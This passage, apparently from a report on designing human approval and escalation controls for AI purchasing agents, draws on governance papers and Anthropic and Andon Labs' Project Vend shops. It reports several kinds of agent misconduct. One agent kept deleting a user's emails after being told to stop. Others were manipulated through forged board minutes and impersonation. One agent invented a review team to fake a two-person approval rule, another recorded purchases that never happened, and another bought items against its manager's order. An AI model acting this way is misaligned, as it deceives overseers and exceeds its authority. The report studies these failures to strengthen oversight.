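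An unfamiliar payee matters because it raises the chance that a proposal was bad before the vote. Suppose 10% of proposals involving new suppliers are bad, instead of 2%. With the shared blind spot, the chance that a unanimously approved proposal is bad rises to 0.93%, and a $20 review is worth its cost for purchases above about $2,150. The $4,000 purchase would then be worth reviewing if the supplier were new, but not if the supplier were established.

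In theory, an agent should ask a person when its confidence is low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent whose confidence is accurate should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). If a review costs $20 and an error costs $4,000, that threshold is 99.5%. An agent that overstates its confidence by one percentage point will act when its real chance of being right is 98.5%, accepting an expected loss of $60 to avoid a $20 review.

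Their experiments suggest that such errors are common. They tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was more likely to act than ask once that accuracy passed about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano was about 91%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7% of the time, which rose to 87.1% when it reasoned for longer and the prompt stated that an error cost four times as much as asking. These are small models from 2025, but the results are a good reason to let software apply the threshold, using error rates measured on past decisions.

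The confidence threshold below which an agent should ask also depends on how reliable the person is. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) sets it at the person's reliability minus the cost ratio, instead of 1 minus the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 0.5%, the threshold falls from 99.5% to 94.5% if the person is right only 95% of the time, so an agent that is correctly 97% sure should decide alone.

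### Rules that consider earlier actions

Some actions are dangerous only because of what came before them. Reading a confidential contract and emailing a supplier may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the contract could leak it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that cover the whole sequence. Each rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, its proposed next step, and a shared record of what other agents have done. It returns the probability that the next step would break the rule.

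Software combines these probabilities into the chance that the step breaks at least one rule. Three rules that each return 10% give 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Depending on the result, the software lets the step through, blocks it, or pauses the agent, for example to ask a person. For most rules, the software can check a short running summary instead of rereading the whole history. The summary might record the most sensitive data the agent has read. For the buying agent, one rule could make the software ask a person if the agent had changed the supplier's bank details earlier in the same task.

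The example rule for human approval needs to be tighter before a company could use it for payments. It blocks a high-risk agent's external action if no approval appears among the earlier steps. Read literally, the rule would let one approval at the start of a task cover every later payment in that task. It should require approval of the specific payment being made.

The combined score can also mislead. Ten rules that each return 5% combine to about 40%, even if the same harmless fact triggers all ten. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can block an action that no single rule would block, and they suggest logging the decisions of new rules before enforcing them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a system. Kyvvu's scores so far rate severity and aren't measured probabilities, so a company can't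 yet use them in the review-cost calculation.

### The Escalate operation

Software outside the agent has to enforce the wait for approval, just as it has to enforce a spending cap. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

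Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes how such software could work. In this June design, one component, the reasoning plane, judges each action, and four others enforce the decision across networks, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll it back. Escalate works in four stages:

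1. **Suspension.** The software saves the agent's current state and stops it. For a payment, this must happen before the instruction leaves the company, because afterwards the company can only try to reverse it.
2. **Routing.** The software registers the pending request, attaches the context and notifies a higher authority.
3. **Answer.** The authority accepts or rejects the action, or chooses another operation. A manager could allow the $4,000 purchase but narrow the agent's permissions so that it can't order from that supplier again.
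4. **Resumption.** The software applies the answer to the saved state, and the agent continues from there if the answer allows it.

The higher authority can be another agent, so a company that wants a person to decide must require it. The buying agent still can't use the approval channel, and the software still repeats its checks before paying. Tallam tested the core of the decision software, mainly its speed and the integrity of its records, but not escalations answered by real people.

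*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example of such a request, specifying who decides, what kind of decision it is, when the request goes out and how it reaches the person. In the example, the person who started the task approves an email once the agent has written it, and a language model detects when the email is ready for approval. The $4,000 purchase needs different settings. Ordinary software can check the amount and the payee, and someone other than the employee who wants the machine should approve the purchase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation because someone who benefits from an action has a reason not to intervene.

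### What the approver needs to see

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), every request to a person should include who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why the software couldn't decide, what work is paused, and what will restart it. The guide also advises asking for the person's own judgement before showing them the agent's recommendation. For a purchase, the manager would see the quotation and the price history before the five votes.

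A short approval request can hide what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving the command also permits any code hidden in the script. A request to "pay invoice 1042" has the same problem if it doesn't mention that the supplier's bank account is new. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. More detail doesn't always help, so the unusual facts should come first.

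After a unanimous vote, the approver also needs one of the outside checks described earlier, such as a phone call to the supplier. The $11,600 figure assumes that the approver catches every bad purchase, which is unlikely if they only reread a quotation that fooled the panel.

### Sending only the difficult cases

Selective escalation means letting a cheap model settle the cases it can handle and pass on the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. A small model judged each pair of answers first and passed it to a stronger model if its confidence was too low. If even the strongest model wasn't confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

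The researchers measured a model's confidence by showing it examples of human preferences, asking it to imitate several annotators, and checking how much the imitations agreed. They then used a few hundred human-labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold for each model. When the target was 85% agreement with people, the system reached it in 91% of 1,000 runs. It gave a verdict on 63.2% of comparisons, and the most expensive model, GPT-4, made only 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 had to judge every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

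These escalations went to stronger models, but the comparisons left without a verdict are the ones a company would send to a person. People also found them harder, with 81.5% of annotators siding with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the other comparisons. People's answers may therefore be least reliable in the cases they are most often asked to decide.

The level of agreement is also far too low for payments. A company would need to check about 460 automatically approved purchases and find no bad ones to show, with the same 90% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% are bad. The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the ones used for calibration, and a new type of fraud would not resemble them.

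### People who approve nearly everything

A person's review is worth much less if they approve out of habit. In the study by Anthropic, the testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the break-even point for a $20 review after a unanimous vote would rise from $11,600 to about $85,000. At the 5% they blocked after fifty or more prompts, it would be about $232,000.

Many users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

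In Anthropic's study, the automated check that replaces the prompts blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the check asks a person to decide. This catches an agent that keeps trying, but no person is asked about a dangerous action that the check wrongly allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

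In Yan's study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. They may have done better than the coding testers because the day was short and bad actions were common. In a company where only 2% of proposals are bad, approvers get far less practice at refusing.

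Other participants in the same study could write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

The company should therefore estimate how many requests a trigger will produce before using it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends converting percentages into expected numbers of cases. In the blind-spot example, asking after every unanimous approval would send a person 580 of every 1,000 proposals, only one of which would be bad. Asking after every narrow refusal would add about eight proposals.

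### Batches and random audits

Batching requests reduces interruptions and lets a person compare purchases. Eight payments of $500 look more suspicious on one list than in eight separate messages. If batching cut the cost of a review from $20 to $12, reviewing a purchase after a unanimous vote would be worth the cost above about $7,000. Users reject Claude Code's plans more often than its single commands, which gives some support to larger, less frequent decisions, but they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. An "approve all" button would waste the benefit, so each purchase on the list needs its own decision. Urgent purchases can't wait for the next batch.

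Random audits sample the purchases that no trigger selects. They also stop an agent or supplier from escaping review by staying below a known amount. But they rarely catch any particular bad purchase. Suppose a company handles 1,000 proposals a month and audits 5% of the 580 unanimous approvals. The 29 audits would cost $580 a month and find a bad purchase about once every 20 months.

Reviewing agents' actions is worth more when mistakes spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models agents whose unreviewed errors affect later actions. A false supplier record, for instance, could mislead every later purchase that relies on it. In the paper's example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet it is best to review about a fifth of actions. The share depends on how quickly errors spread, which a company would have to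 estimate.

The approvers need testing as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in what they review and rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. The review-cost calculation assumes that a manager catches every error, but it can instead use the share of planted errors that the manager catches.

### When nobody answers

A request that nobody answers should end in refusal. Tallam's definition of Escalate includes no deadline, so an unanswered request could suspend the agent and tie up the $4,000 indefinitely. The Pause operation can have a time limit, but the agent resumes when it expires. A company that used Pause to wait for a manager would therefore have to check for a recorded approval before letting the payment through.

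Refusing by default still has a cost. If 10% of requests after a unanimous vote go unanswered, the company forgoes about $40 of benefit per request on average, twice the cost of the review, so a second approver is worth having. The software could ask the manager first, ask a deputy if the manager hasn't answered after two hours, and refuse the purchase and release the money if neither has answered by the end of the day. When Anthropic's coding agent runs with no one to ask, the software ends the process once the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions.

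If an approval arrives after the deadline, the agent shouldn't act on it, because the money may have gone to another purchase. The agent can submit a new proposal with the current price. Until then, the refusal has to cover other ways of making the same purchase, because agents look for alternatives after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

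## What happened when an AI manager approved an AI shopkeeper's spending?

The AI manager approved about eight in every nine requests to treat customers leniently, and it probably helped the business less than ordinary checklists did. It was part of Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, had AI agents run small shops in offices. Unlike most of the earlier experiments in this report, Project Vend involved real money and real customers. The project had no control group, so it shows some of the ways an AI approver can fail but not how often one would.

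### A shopkeeper working alone

In the first phase, in 2025, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic reports that Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research first.

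Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when employees were 99% of the customers. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. A spending cap would have limited its cube purchases but not its discounts.

### A manager with the power to refuse

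For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how the manager set sales targets and discussed strategy with Claudius, the shopkeeper, in a private channel. In one message, the manager required its approval for all financial decisions and banned profit margins below 50%. Its approval didn't release any money. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it still had to go to a person for every purchase.

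After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of an item. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $5 and 20 refunds of $30 a month, which costs $500 + $600 = $1,100. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the cost rises to $100 + $1,800 = $1,900. Anthropic doesn't give the real amounts, and the shop may have owed some of those refunds, so the total could have risen or fallen. A single monthly budget for discounts, gifts, refunds and credits would have prevented the agents from replacing one with another.

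The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many, or 89% of the total. That rate alone doesn't prove that the manager was careless. In the running example, where 98% of proposals are good, a reviewer with a 10% error rate approves 88% of all proposals. Claudius, however, was asking for exceptions, and a larger share of those were probably bad for the shop. If half were bad, the manager must have approved at least 78% of the bad ones to reach 89% overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests deserved approval, so the manager's error rate is unknown.

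Claudius generally accepted the manager's authority, but the manager's decisions caused problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment in which two agents ran daily operations under a CEO agent. Over several months, the company saw neither agent try to overrule or sidestep a CEO decision.

Part of the explanation may be that the manager and the shopkeeper, Claudius, talked so much. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say the manager began by strictly protecting profit margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, the manager would agree to an exception, and after more messages the two would hold the same view. The agent that wanted the exception therefore also supplied the argument for it, much like a buying agent that writes the only summary its reviewers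 read.

Some of these conversations went on all night and drifted into "eternal transcendence". Petersson guesses that the agents' context windows filled up with each other's messages, and that both agents fell back into the helpful-assistant role they had learned in training. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the exchanges. A limit on tokens or rounds would at least have made them cheaper.

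### Shared blind spots and required procedures

Anthropic concludes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which it considers unsurprising because both ran on the same model. This explanation is plausible, since researchers have measured correlated errors between models. But Anthropic didn't try a manager built on a different model, and the long conversations could have produced much the same result. A manager running another company's model might also have been too lenient if training had made it equally eager to help.

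According to Anthropic, making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also showed what the shop had paid for each item. These changes gave Claudius information about costs, whereas the manager mostly gave a second opinion from the same model. For the $4,000 machine, a company might gain more from making the buying agent collect current prices from several suppliers than from adding a supervisor.

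A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than the manager, partly because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. The manager's minimum margin may have had little effect on merchandise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads Anthropic's charts as showing a loss of about 50% on each branded hat. Some of those sales may have come before the rule, but software that rejected prices below the minimum would have prevented any after it.

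The people who ran the project ranked procedures above the manager, but the results can't confirm that judgement. No second shop ran without a manager for comparison. Over the same months, the team upgraded the model twice, added tools, rewrote the instructions, and opened shops in New York and London. Customers also grew tired of haggling. The Decoder read the charts as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October, but any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases.

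A better test would give Claudius the same customer requests with no manager, with a manager running on the same model, and with a manager running on a different model. That test still would not show how a panel of five reviewers voting secretly on the original evidence would perform. Such a panel would be very different from Seymour Cash, a single approver that also set sales targets and negotiated with the agent it supervised.

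### An unlawful contract that both agents liked

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager responded enthusiastically and drafted the terms itself. The contract covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher than the agreed price, or receive it if the market price was lower.

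Anthropic reads the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, as banning this kind of contract. Neither agent noticed the problem until another employee told them, and the manager then cancelled the plan. The second approval didn't help because both agents lacked the same knowledge. A spending cap might not have helped either. The stated value of $260 would fit within most caps, but each dollar that onions rose above $0.65 a pound would have cost the shop $400. A rule that sent every new type of contract to a person would have caught the problem, even if nobody had anticipated a contract for onions.

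Having a manager can also give an agent an excuse for a bad proposal. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone objected that it had no authority to employ people, Claudius replied that the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. One remark is weak evidence, but a company should check whether its buying agent submits worse proposals once it knows others will review them.

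### False claims about votes and authority

Claudius held a vote among employees to name the AI manager. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The people running the project had to give the role back to the AI manager.

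Andon Labs' founders recall that one participant in the same vote made an even larger false claim, convincing Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion. The suggestion then received 164,000 votes. A fixed list of voters, which would also prevent duplicate voters, would have blocked both claims. The software should also lock the question before voting starts, because Claudius changed a vote about a name into a vote about who was in charge.

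The Wall Street Journal tested two versions of the system in its newsroom from mid-November 2025, as Joanna Stern describes in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The first had no manager and used the older Sonnet 3.7. Nearly 70 journalists could message it, and they soon persuaded it to set every price to zero. The second used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as manager. For a while it refused price cuts and special orders.

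Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, then gave Claudius forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's "approval authorities" and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned the manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager told it to accept nothing until one of four named people had confirmed the meeting. But after the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the forged decision, and everything in the machine became free.

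Both agents had judged the document correctly at first, so more suspicion would not necessarily have saved the shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and limits. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's team of stress testers, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Whatever the cause, the manager's authority depended on what the agents believed at the time. If the software had required the right credential to change that authority, the forged minutes would have had no effect even if the agents had believed them.

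An agent can also invent the approvals it reports. Andon Labs' safety report describes one that made up a pricing team of four named people and told a customer that at least two members reviewed every price change. A company that relied on the agent's account would have believed it had a two-person rule. The approval record must therefore come from the software that collects the votes.

### What the person at the checkout stopped

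In another Andon Labs case, someone copied the Slack profile of one of the company's employees. The agent could see only users' names, and the impostor persuaded it to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete the purchase. Andon Labs decided to keep requiring a person to complete high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

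Human approval was less effective in the newsroom. In the first version, a person had to approve purchases, but Claudius obtained a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop ended with a loss of more than $1,000. Stern, who approved the purchases, was there to see what the agent would do, so a manager protecting a real budget would probably have refused more of them.

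The second version started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. This limit would have kept it from buying another PlayStation on its own. The limit couldn't protect the stock already in the machine, because the AI could give that stock away without placing an order.

Agents can also take on debts without buying anything. During a promotion in another Andon Labs shop, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The shop received nothing and owed the customer about $49,000. After someone questioned whether the promotion was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders made during the promotion. A company's spending cap should therefore cover any credit its agents issue, just as it covers the minimum cost of a contract.

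### Newer models and larger businesses

Newer models seem to have made the manager less necessary as a check on prices. Petersson and Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the office shop now ran on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius was better at avoiding low quotes. Claudius handled daily requests, while the manager now worked on new projects, such as selling mystery boxes. This is the founders' impression, without published figures to support it.

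By then the agents could also buy from Amazon themselves using a web browser. Once, the manager told Claudius not to buy an item because the manager would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message. The manager complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders. An approver that can only send messages may be too late to stop a purchase. If the payment had required the manager's recorded approval, the order would not have gone through until the manager gave it.

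Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs' larger businesses, its stores and cafés, also each have a lead agent that directs others handling purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. If the Stockholm café was set up this way, having a lead agent didn't prevent the order for 6,000 napkins.

Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to mislead an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. This was a better result than with the forged minutes, but Vendo had also refused requests for firearms and marijuana, so it may have objected to the goods without recognising the forgery. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Those records would also have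 misled a supervisor, which is a reason to check them against the supplier's order confirmations.

Andon Labs also uses separate AI agents to watch its shopkeepers for harmful behaviour. To save money, the company gives each watcher only a short stretch of messages, which is often too little to show whether a shopkeeper is telling the truth. A more capable model later reads longer records. The company doesn't report how many problems either method catches or misses.

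Luna, an AI agent, manages a San Francisco store with human workers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run the business, including its two employees. Luna had hired both workers itself, according to Lichtenberg. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone first had to remind it of a policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). An AI manager could forget a spending rule in the same way, which is another reason to have software enforce it.
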